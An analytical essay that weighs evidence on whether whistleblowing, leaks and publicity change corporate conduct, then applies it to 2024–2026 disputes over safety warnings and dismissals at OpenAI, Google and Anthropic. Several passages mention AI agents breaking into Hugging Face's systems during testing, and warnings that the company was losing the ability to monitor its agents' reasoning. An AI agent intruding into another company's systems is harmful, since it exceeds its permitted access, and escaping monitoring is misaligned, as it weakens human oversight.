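A whistleblower law can change a company's conduct even if nobody there uses it. In 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) launched a reward programme for whistleblowers under the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis. People whose tips lead to sanctions of more than $1 million receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. A tip about kickbacks at the Brazilian unit of a medical-device maker led to a $30 million penalty and a $4.5 million reward, according to Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work*.

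The programme applied to all American public companies at almost the same time, which left no unaffected group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, therefore used older state laws to define a comparison group. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia offered rewards for exposing a broad range of fraud against the state, which could include accounting fraud at a company whose shares the state's pension fund held. Berger and Lee expected the federal programme to change these companies less because they already had reason to fear a paid whistleblower.

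Berger and Lee examined more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. That range isn't a confidence interval. It covers estimates from different models, each with its own sampling error. They combine the midpoint, 17 percent, with an outside estimate that 11.2 percent of large public companies engage in fraud. Among 1,000 such companies, the number committing fraud would fall from 112 to about 93.

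They also found that the state laws reduced the likelihood of fraud by 11.5 percent, and by more where whistleblowers stood to earn more. The larger effect where rewards were higher makes it less likely that something unrelated to whistleblowing explains the results.

The study's weak point is its measure of fraud. Berger and Lee couldn't rely on counts of detected fraud, because a whistleblower programme changes how much fraud comes to light as well as how much occurs. Counts of incidents in an AI developer's log have the same problem. Berger and Lee instead used the F-score, which draws on signs such as business performance and outside financing to estimate the probability that a company has misstated its accounts. But a company's F-score can fall because its business has changed. The study period began during the financial crisis, so if the two groups of companies recovered differently,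 their scores could have diverged without any change in how much fraud they committed.

The estimate could also be too low, because the comparison companies became subject to Dodd-Frank too, and any improvement it caused at those companies reduces the measured difference.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) describes a study that used other measures of aggressive accounting and reached a similar conclusion about the programme. Related work by the same researchers found that companies that lobbied over the programme had weaker internal compliance systems and put less emphasis on employee reporting than those that didn't. Companies' opposition to a whistleblower law may therefore be poor evidence that the law is unnecessary.

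### Internal hotlines and later lawsuits

Most concerns never reach a regulator. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies, all from one provider of reporting systems. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and those they had cost them less.

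The two researchers described an earlier version of the work in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The table shows the differences associated with using the system one standard deviation more, a typical gap between a company and the average.

| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
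| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Reports and lawsuits moved in opposite directions, even though one obvious bias works against this result. Serious problems at a company should increase both, so the two would probably rise together if reports did nothing.

Good management is harder to rule out as an explanation. Companies that actively used the systems were older and more profitable than others, and in a subsample, companies with weaker corporate governance used them less. Competent managers might encourage staff to speak up and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons, in which case installing a hotline at a badly run company would achieve little. Stubben and Welch had no event that suddenly changed the number of reports at some companies but not others, so their causal evidence is weaker than Berger and Lee's.

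Their results still challenge a common reason for discouraging internal reports, because they found no evidence that active use of a system led to more reports to regulators. They interpret a high report count as a sign that managers hear about problems early, which fits what Edmondson found in hospital units.

### A leak at one bank

Publicity can also affect companies that it doesn't mention. In February 2008 the public learned that Heinrich Kieber had leaked customer files from LGT Bank in Liechtenstein. Customers of other banks in tax havens had reason to fear a similar leak. In *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, Johannesen and Stolper (2021) studied how those customers and the banks' investors reacted.

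The Max Planck Society's *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing* (2022) reported that deposits in tax havens fell by more than 10 percent compared with deposits in other countries. In a 2017 working paper, Johannesen and Stolper reported that shares in Swiss banks known for their links to tax evasion lost 2.2 percent of their value in the first four days. The fall in deposits matters more because it shows that customers changed their behavior, while share prices only reflect investors' expectations.

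The results are hard to interpret because a global financial crisis was under way in 2008, and people moved money between countries for many reasons. Johannesen and Stolper considered whether another simultaneous shock, or simply bad press, could explain the results. According to the EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits*, they found that other media events didn't cause similar falls in share prices, and that the banks most involved in tax evasion lost the most value. A general crisis wouldn't explain the second finding unless those banks were also the most exposed to it.

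Even if the leak drove the deposits away, some customers may have moved their money into assets that were harder to trace. The leak would then have reduced one form of tax evasion by more than it reduced tax evasion overall.

Later leaks had similar but smaller effects, perhaps because customers had learned most of what they needed to know about the risk from the first one, or because the most nervous customers had already left. If either is true, a tenth scandal would have less influence than the first.

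### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The most convincing estimate of the effect of publicity comes from OSHA's routine enforcement. In May 2009, OSHA headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Some offices were already doing this. In April 2009, one release described a Georgia poultry plant that lacked standard guardrails and used flexible cords in place of fixed wiring, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

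In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared what happened after penalties just above and just below the cutoff. OSHA hadn't announced the rule, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just under the cutoff. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017) checked for signs of manipulation and found no unusual cluster of penalties on either side.

The main outcome was the number of violations that inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. The appendix to Johnson gives results from 9,761 inspections in the three years after a penalty. Regional offices often ignored the rule, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. It also reduced violations at nearby workplaces by 0.40 per inspection. If the press releases caused all of this reduction, the effect of one press release was:

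0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

The estimated drop is 73 percent of the average of 2.3 violations. But the standard error is 0.64, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, or from less than a fifth of the average to more than all of it. Violations almost certainly fell, but the size of the drop is much less certain.

The effect weakened with distance. Across all workplaces within 50 kilometres, a press release reduced violations by 0.66 per inspection, with an interval of about 0.2 to 1.2. The total effect could still be large, because many more workplaces lie within that distance. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release. In the 2017 version, the figure was "at least 40", although the estimated effect on workplaces within five kilometres was almost the same. The number of equivalent inspections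 therefore depends heavily on the method of conversion.

#### What employers changed

The results suggest that employers responded to OSHA's press releases by improving compliance broadly, not just with the rules the releases showed OSHA had enforced. At workplaces near the penalised one, violations of the rules it had broken fell by 0.22 per inspection. Violations of all other rules fell by the same amount, though this was a smaller proportional fall (15 percent against 25 percent). Violations were still lower two to three years later.

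The evidence is weaker for the publicised workplace itself. Penalties above the cutoff led to 1.4 fewer violations at its later inspections (standard error 0.56), but this includes inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident. Without these, the reduction was 0.64 (standard error 0.74), and the 254 remaining inspections were too few to show whether there was any effect.

The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) describes improvements at both the publicised workplace and those nearby. Johnson's figures support the claim about nearby workplaces much better than the claim about the publicised one.

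#### Why it worked where unions were strong

Johnson also split nearby workplaces, this time those within ten kilometres, by the strength of local trade unions. A press release reduced violations by about 1.8 per inspection where unions were strong, but the estimated effect was almost exactly zero where they were weak. The same contrast appeared between states without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions, and states with them.

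Johnson concludes that employers improved safety to avoid costly reactions from workers, who could use the bad publicity to demand better conditions. Union strength wasn't randomly assigned, and unionised areas differ in other ways, such as their industries and politics, so this explanation is less certain than the finding that press releases reduced violations. But it fits the results for both measures of union strength, and if employers had simply feared OSHA, safety should have improved everywhere.

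#### Who gets inspected

The most serious objection is that researchers see violations only where inspectors go. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025), which uses data on more than one million tips to OSHA, reports that tips trigger about 22 percent of the agency's inspections. If a press release encourages workers to complain about small hazards, inspectors will visit safer workplaces than before, and the average number of violations will fall even if no employer has changed its practices. If a press release prevents accidents at the worst workplaces, inspectors will have fewer reasons to go there, which also changes the average.

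Johnson therefore repeated one analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned on its own initiative. Penalties at nearby workplaces fell by roughly 43 percent, compared with 45 percent for all inspections. The similar estimates are reassuring, although the one from planned inspections is less precise (p = 0.07 instead of 0.005). Johnson also found fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents, a more direct sign that workplaces had become safer.

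### Learning from failed launches

All these studies involve companies with some reason to fear exposure. *Failing to Learn?* (Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, 2010) examines something closer to pure learning, in organisations that launch rockets into orbit. It separates each organisation's past launches into successes and failures, and examines how each kind of experience related to the results of later launches.

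Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and the knowledge from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned. This supports the idea that a serious incident can improve an AI developer's routines even if nobody punishes the company.

Launch failures are a more reliable measure than the incident counts in earlier sections, because an organisation can hardly hide a rocket that fails to reach orbit. Changes in candour therefore can't explain much of the result. Survivorship might explain some of it, since organisations that failed and didn't learn may have lost their customers or funding and stopped launching. The organisations with both past failures and later launches would then be unusually good learners.

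Madsen and Desai's results also can't show how much of the improvement came from learning what went wrong and how much came from outside pressure. A failed launch gives engineers data about what broke, but it also angers customers and officials. This matters for whistleblowing because a company may learn of a problem from an employee's warning without facing that pressure.

### What happens to the staff

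Two other studies followed employees after corporate wrongdoing. Salil Gadgil and Jason Sockin's *Caught in the Act* used reviews and pay reports that workers post on Glassdoor. It found that after corporate scandals, employees rated their companies less favourably and their pay fell. The scandals therefore hurt people who had nothing to do with the misconduct.

Glassdoor reviews come from volunteers, and a scandal may prompt reviews from angry employees who would otherwise have stayed silent. The average rating could then fall even if most employees' opinions hadn't changed. Comparing reviews by people in the same job helps, but it doesn't make the reviewers a random sample.

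In *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees*, Jung Ho Choi and Brandon Gipper linked American census records on workers to SEC enforcement actions for accounting fraud, and compared companies that had committed fraud with similar companies that hadn't. Workers at the fraudulent companies earned less and were more likely to leave, both during the fraud and afterwards. The fraudulent companies also grew during the fraud and shrank after it ended.

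That growth is the best reason not to treat the departures as protests. Managers who invent profits may hire people the company can't afford, and many of those people will lose their jobs when the truth comes out, even if no employee cared about the fraud. Choi and Gipper's results are therefore better evidence of the damage fraud does to workers than of staff leaving on principle.

Neither study shows whether the people most willing to object left first. In the theory Hirschman drew from the Nigerian railway, this matters more than how many people leave.

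### The findings by outcome

The studies cover the three outcomes very unevenly. The table separates effects on the company at the centre of an event from effects on others.

| Outcome | At the company itself | At other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or safety practice | Better accounts after an allegation (Wilde); probably fewer safety violations after a press release, though the evidence is weak (Johnson); better launches after failures (Madsen and Desai) | Fewer safety violations nearby (Johnson); less money in tax havens (Johannesen and Stolper); lower fraud risk when any employee could earn a reward (Berger and Lee) |
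| Reporting | More internal reports go with fewer lawsuits, which doesn't show what makes staff report more (Stubben and Welch) | Heese and Leonelli examine whether OSHA's press releases affect employee whistleblowing |
| Staff | Lower ratings and pay after scandals (Gadgil and Sockin); lower pay and more exits around fraud (Choi and Gipper) | No estimate |

The percentages aren't comparable because a 10 percent fall in deposits, a 17 percent fall in a fraud score and a 73 percent fall in violations measure different things. The violations include minor breaches that an employer can fix in an afternoon.

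The evidence that scandals improve safety is at least as strong for other companies as for the one involved, partly because effects on other companies are easier to estimate. A company in a scandal has usually done something that makes it unlike its rivals, whereas people at a nearby workplace have only read about the scandal. If the pattern holds for AI developers, much of a scandal's benefit may come from changes at other companies, which comparing the company involved with its rivals would miss.

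None of these studies measured conduct, reporting and staff departures at the same companies. Employees at the companies Wilde studied may have become more afraid to speak even as the accounts became cleaner, and his data wouldn't show it. This may not matter much in accounting, because auditors and regulators can still read the accounts. But if an AI developer improved its tests and silenced its staff, outsiders would lose one of their few ways to learn what goes wrong.

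### The gap in health care

Health care workers, like staff at AI developers, often worry about something that is dangerous but breaks no clear rule. This is less common in accounting. Researchers have studied hospital whistleblowing for years but know little about what it changes.

Järvinen and colleagues searched five databases for empirical studies of how health-care organisations handle whistleblowing and found 14 that met their criteria. Ten were qualitative, and eight came from the United Kingdom. None of the designs they describe compares organisations before and after a policy change. They call for more robust evaluations of whistleblowing systems.

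*Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations* (Vian, Agnew and McInnes, 2022) found 22 sources on poorer countries, only one of which was an empirical study. It also describes an earlier review of whistleblowing about patient safety, by Blenkinsopp and colleagues, which found little research on how organisations respond or how often they retaliate. Finance is better studied, but Al-Thani and Wright note that the evidence is concentrated in the United States and the European Union.

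Whistleblower protection may not always work. Vian and colleagues report that a review of anti-corruption experiments in the public sector covered five studies of whistleblowing measures, including a guarantee of immunity for people who reported bribes. The researchers expected more reports and fewer bribes, but the evidence didn't support this. Because journals tend to prefer positive findings, other failures may have gone unpublished.

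### Would AI developers react the same way?

#### Rules and inspectors

When OSHA cites an employer for a missing guardrail, the employer knows what to fix, workers can demand that fix, and the next inspector can check for it. Few rules specify how closely an AI developer must monitor its agents or how long it must test a model, so after a scandal the developer can choose its own remedy and announce that it has dealt with the problem.

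Vague dangers are also harder to report. Järvinen and colleagues found that formal channels in hospitals could discourage staff from reporting less concrete worries, and that requiring staff to turn complex concerns into legally verifiable documents first caused problems. An engineer who thinks a model behaves strangely in tests may have the same difficulty, whereas the accounting studies mostly concern misconduct that an employee could document with a ledger.

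Inspectors provide independent data as well as enforcement. OSHA's staff recorded the violations in Johnson's data, and employers had no control over those records. AI developers produce most of the evidence about themselves, so a similar fall in their reported incidents could just mean that staff had stopped reporting them.

Regulators can influence workplaces without inspecting most of them. Johnson notes that OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than one percent of the workplaces they covered in 2016, yet publicity about a few of those inspections changed practices at other workplaces. An inspector who visited each frontier AI developer twice a year would examine a larger share of the industry.

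#### Penalties

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) reports that whistleblowers' involvement in accounting cases was associated with higher fines for companies and employees, longer prison sentences for executives, and faster enforcement. Regulators may find it easier to punish misconduct when an insider supplies evidence, or insiders may come forward mainly about the worst cases.

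An AI executive who ignores a safety warning faces much less certain consequences, especially if no law required the company to act. If fear of the SEC explains most of the results in Wilde and in Berger and Lee, those results are a poor guide to how AI developers will behave.

Johnson's results are more encouraging. The average OSHA inspection between 2009 and 2013 led to penalties of only about $4,600, so large fines can't explain why employers reacted to the press releases. Publicity seems to have worked because workers could use it.

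#### The bargaining power of staff

AI researchers also have bargaining power, though it comes from their scarcity and not usually from a union. Johnson's comparison of areas with strong and weak unions is probably the best support from another industry for Wiblin's argument that companies respond to this kind of power.

But a union lets workers make demands while keeping their jobs. A researcher whose main leverage is the threat to resign can use it only once, and the company may replace her. Many AI researchers also own shares that lose value if a release is late, so they benefit less clearly from caution than a worker standing next to an unguarded machine does. The 2024 open letter from staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied collective pressure, but it didn't give the signatories a union's power to negotiate.

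#### The number of companies

Publicity may also work differently in an industry with so few companies. After a press release about a poultry plant, nearby managers may realize for the first time that their own violations could end up in the newspaper, whereas every frontier developer already knows that journalists are watching.

If later disclosures teach companies less about the risk of exposure, as the tax-haven leaks suggest, the first major scandal at an AI developer should change the industry more than the fifth. But AI scandals differ from one another, and a company used to reports of resignations may still be shocked to learn that its AI agents have broken into another company's computer systems.

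#### The cost of doing better

Many workplace violations are cheap to correct compared with the damage they cause, and an employer that installs a guardrail doesn't lose its market to a rival that hasn't. Some AI safety measures are similar, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy or recording what agents do during tests. Delaying a model by three months is different because competitors may use that time to win customers.

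The studies from other industries are therefore most useful for predicting changes that are cheap to make and easy for outsiders to check. They give much less reason to expect publicity to make a developer give up a lead over its rivals, because none of the companies studied had to sacrifice anything comparable to satisfy its critics.

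## AI developers after internal warnings, open letters and departures

The clearest example of a disclosure changing a frontier developer's practices remains OpenAI's exit agreements, which were easy to change and easy for outsiders to check. When Daniel Kokotajlo left the company in April 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The news site Vox exposed the terms on May 17. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have existed. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the non-disparagement terms.

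Altman also said that OpenAI had been rewriting its exit paperwork for about a month. If so, OpenAI would have made part of the change without press coverage, though perhaps not without Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign at around the time the rewriting began. Publicity probably explains why OpenAI also released people who had signed the old version, since new paperwork helps only people who leave later and nothing public suggests that OpenAI had planned to release the others. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its long-term safety team, resigned in the same week as the Vox story. Their departures added to the pressure but don't explain why OpenAI changed this particular clause.

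The effect on staff is harder to judge, because some of the safety researchers who left OpenAI that summer may have been waiting until they could leave without risking their shares. A rise in departures would therefore be weak evidence that the disclosure had failed.

### The "right to warn" letter

The new contracts made it safer to criticise OpenAI, but they didn't require the company to test or monitor its models any differently. The open letter of June 2024 asked for more. Eleven of its 13 signatories came from OpenAI, four of them still working there, and most of the eleven withheld their names, according to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*. They asked AI companies to:

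- stop making or enforcing non-disparagement agreements;
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- let staff take concerns to the public without fear of dismissal or a lawsuit.

OpenAI told Techopedia that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and was proud of its record. As evidence of caution, it said it had spent more than six months preparing GPT-4 for release and had held back a voice tool and the video generator Sora. It took these steps before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have caused them.

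OpenAI had already largely met the first request. It partly met the second in October 2024, when it published its policy on raising concerns, but by then others were asking too. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reports that a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman in July about the company's safety commitments and asked for answers by August 13. The senators may have been reacting to the employees' letter, so the letter could have influenced OpenAI through them. Even with the policy published, outsiders still can't see what happens to the concerns that staff raise.

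There is much less evidence about safety work itself. A few weeks after the letter, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who led the team that tracked catastrophic risks, to a job focused on AI reasoning. The company told CNBC, whose report NBC Los Angeles carried, that he would still work on core AI safety. People could disagree about whether the move was a loss for safety, but it doesn't show whether the letter led OpenAI to test its next model more carefully.

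### Google and Timnit Gebru

Google had a similar dispute four years earlier. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, had co-written a paper on the harms of large language models, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. In late 2020, managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's staff from it. She asked for an explanation, set conditions for staying, and criticised the company in an email to an internal group. Google said in December that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says that Google fired her.

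More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the way Gebru's departure had made staff doubt their place at the company and promised a review. In February 2021, Google announced changes to how it approved research papers and handled sensitive departures. On the same day it fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. Mitchell had been searching her old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, who managed both women, resigned that April.

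Google rewrote some procedures within three months but lost the three people best placed to insist on them. The protest most likely led to the new rules on departures, since they dealt with exactly what staff had complained about. No public evidence shows that the affair changed how Google built its language models. The paper drew far more readers than it would have if Google had approved it.

### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

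Newspapers covered both Kokotajlo and Gebru within weeks. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring stayed out of the news for months, so their case is the closest thing to a test of internal reports without publicity. They say their emails led to no new safeguards before the July break-in at Hugging Face.

The emails were part of a longer series of complaints. Two employees told the New York Times that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software that managed day-to-day safety. DT Next reports that, according to the employees, executives brushed these questions aside or acted on them too slowly. "Too slowly" implies that OpenAI did act on some of them, so "ignored" may be slightly too harsh.

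OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He also said it had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. He didn't dispute the emails in his published reply. OpenAI had earlier left the warnings out when it answered questions from Representative Greg Casar of Texas on August 31, according to a later letter from Casar and other House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

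Outsiders who reported security holes to OpenAI fared better, though not at first. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called their efforts "pretty sad", but he later apologised and the company paid them $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. OpenAI fixed it only after one of the researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

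These outsiders had two advantages over the employees. They could demonstrate a specific fault that an engineer could repair, whereas better monitoring would have slowed tests that executives wanted to finish. They could also publish their findings. There are too few cases to tell which advantage mattered more.

#### Years of complaints about security

OpenAI's staff had been complaining for even longer about the security of its offices, code and research. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members after an outsider hacked into OpenAI, according to the Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. Three people told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including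 the sandboxes (closed environments) where researchers test new models.

OpenAI says it now carries out such reviews and restricts access to sensitive work. Staff had asked for changes in this direction, but the changes came after several events that would have worried any management. In July, Hacktron's researchers had reached some of the company's internal systems, including its main code repository. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The years of complaints may still have mattered, because they gave executives a list of what to fix once they had decided to act.

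Reuters' questions may also have had an effect. After the agency asked for comment but before it published, OpenAI announced in a blog post that it was planning its "next internal security sprint". But "next" suggests that the company had run such sprints before, so the questions may have affected only the timing of the announcement.

### Two resignations and a petition

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence and cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

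Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. On the same day Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but other insiders were speaking out too. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) reports that the essay came after Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI act as people intend, wrote that AI might destroy humanity within a decade.

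Some of the change had also begun before Coxon resigned. Both companies had paused some evaluations during the summer to add monitoring, and Anthropic had recently said it would put safety before speed when the two conflicted. KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face breach contributed to Coxon's resignation. The breach could therefore have caused both his warning and the companies' promises, which would make the warning look more influential than it was.

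To separate the two, an investigator would look for a step that Anthropic took after September 8 and had not planned before. One candidate is a delay in the first stage of training a recent model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the delay had allowed for more security, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios). The spokesperson's remark doesn't date the delay, so it may have come before the posts. No published figures show whether other staff followed Coxon in leaving.

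When David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, the company lost someone who had helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He explained his decision in an Atlantic essay that The Indian Express summarises. OpenAI relied on what it calls iterative deployment, in which it released systems and strengthened their safeguards as problems emerged. Robinson argued that "the time for trial and error is over" and that advanced AI needs the kind of care that engineers take with nuclear power and aviation.

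OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In September, it had paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions came before the essay, so it can't have caused them. They are some evidence against Robinson's charge, although stopping work after safeguards have failed is close to the trial and error he was criticising.

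An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that by late November the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. These are closer to what Robinson wanted than anything else OpenAI has announced since he left. But California had also sued OpenAI that month, accusing it of putting growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A state lawsuit is a stronger reason to change a policy than a magazine article, and Robinson's essay may mainly have helped people who were already pressing the company.

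#### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees have also asked the US government to act. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the government to pace AI development. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 percent of all staff at frontier developers. Even half that share would be large for a public request that might slow down the signers' own employers.

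The leaders of both companies have supported the general idea, Amodei in his essay and Altman by praising a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Such support requires little of a company while no limits exist. A company can also back a government rule without giving up any of its lead, because the rule would bind its rivals too. This is also the best argument for the petition, since a shared rule avoids the disadvantage of holding back alone that Rodriguez describes.

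President Trump has called the demands for a slowdown a "hoax", according to The New Voice of Ukraine, so the petition has not succeeded. Its effect on the companies depends on whether they delay any models while they wait for a rule.

### The October dismissals

On October 1, OpenAI fired Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all openly criticised the company or the industry. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very glad he was allowed to say so. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans.

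In September, OpenAI's security team had called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats, according to The Free Press Journal. The team reportedly found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face breach at the company's invitation.

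The researchers have each described what OpenAI told them. The table draws on their posts and joint letter, as reported by The Indian Express (2026), Financial Express and KJZZ.

| Researcher | Role in recent safety efforts | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
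| Balesni | Worked on a cross-company commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Signed and promoted "Pacing the Frontier" | Access to an executive's email inbox | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

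Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

OpenAI's research leaders reject this. They say the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter describes. According to their statement, OpenAI has never fired anyone for raising concerns, forgives mistakes made in good faith and had championed the three's voices. The company has not said what the further breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

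Both accounts leave something unexplained. If OpenAI wanted to silence critics, it is unclear why it tolerated their public criticism until a leak investigation began. Disappearing messages to an outsider would also worry any company looking for a leak, though many people use them for ordinary privacy. But a leak would not explain why Korbak and Balesni heard complaints about contact with safety organisations, which was part of their work. All three also deny being the source of the article that started the investigation.

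The three may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly against them than it would have against quieter employees. Checking this would require records of how OpenAI treated other staff who mishandled similar information, and only OpenAI has those.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, after he had taken security concerns to the board. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Critics see a pattern of firing safety advocates, but a company that enforced its rules evenly could also fire more of them than other staff. The people who worry most about safety also tend to talk most to outside safety groups, so they have more chances to break a confidentiality rule. The effect on safety could be just as bad as if the company had targeted them, which is a reason to make the rules clear whatever OpenAI's motive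 was.

### The aftermath

The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models and support open dialogue with other safety researchers. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed". Thezvi, a blogger who doubts OpenAI's account, observes that the company would have said this whether or not it was true. He suggests that a better test is whether OpenAI acts on another of the researchers' requests and sets out exactly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

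On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which partly met the first request. The company linked the agreements to an accord it had signed at the White House on September 29, two days before the dismissals, so the researchers' letter was at most one reason for them. All three consider the agreements weaker than what Altman had promised, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

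On October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions about the dismissals, with answers due by November 13. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

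No reply from OpenAI appears to be public, though the company may have answered privately. Democrats were the minority party in the House and could not compel an answer alone, so OpenAI risks little for now by not answering. An answer to the question about other dismissals would be valuable evidence, because outsiders currently know only of the cases in which someone chose to speak.

On November 24, Axios published Mills' report on fears at OpenAI and Anthropic. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profit over safety.

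The dismissals didn't silence everyone, but the sources in Mills' report spoke anonymously. In September, several employees had criticised the industry's direction under their own names. Casar responded that the public deserved to hear "directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

The employees may have stayed anonymous out of fear, or because of what they were discussing. An employee can share a general worry about extinction without revealing anything confidential, but that is much harder when describing an unreleased model. Anthropic's staff also spoke anonymously, although Anthropic hadn't fired the three employees. The dismissals may have frightened people across the industry, or anonymity may have been normal for this kind of story and had little to do with the dismissals.

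### How a fear of speaking would show

The dismissed researchers say that their former colleagues are afraid. They are in a position to know some of those colleagues, but they also have a dispute with OpenAI. Thezvi notes that people still at the company had not commented publicly on the dismissals, but their silence could reflect fear, legal advice or a belief that OpenAI was right.

An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could check whether internal reports fell more among people who had worked with the three dismissed employees or with outside safety groups than among everyone else. Suppose the first group filed 40 reports in the quarter before October 1 and 20 in the following quarter, while everyone else filed 100 and then 90. Reports would have fallen by 50 percent in the first group and by 10 percent among everyone else, a gap of 40 percentage points.

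Part of that gap may exist because the three no longer work there. If they wrote 12 of the first group's 40 reports, then reports from their remaining colleagues fell from 28 to 20, or 29 percent, and the gap shrinks to 19 points. The investigator should therefore count only reports from people who were present in both quarters. If the dismissals also frightened the rest of the company, this smaller gap would understate their effect.

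The channels staff choose can also suggest whether they are afraid. Frightened staff would probably move from signed reports to the anonymous hotline, and from written messages to conversations that leave no record. If signed reports fell and anonymous ones did not rise, the reason would be less clear, because staff might distrust the hotline or have less to report.

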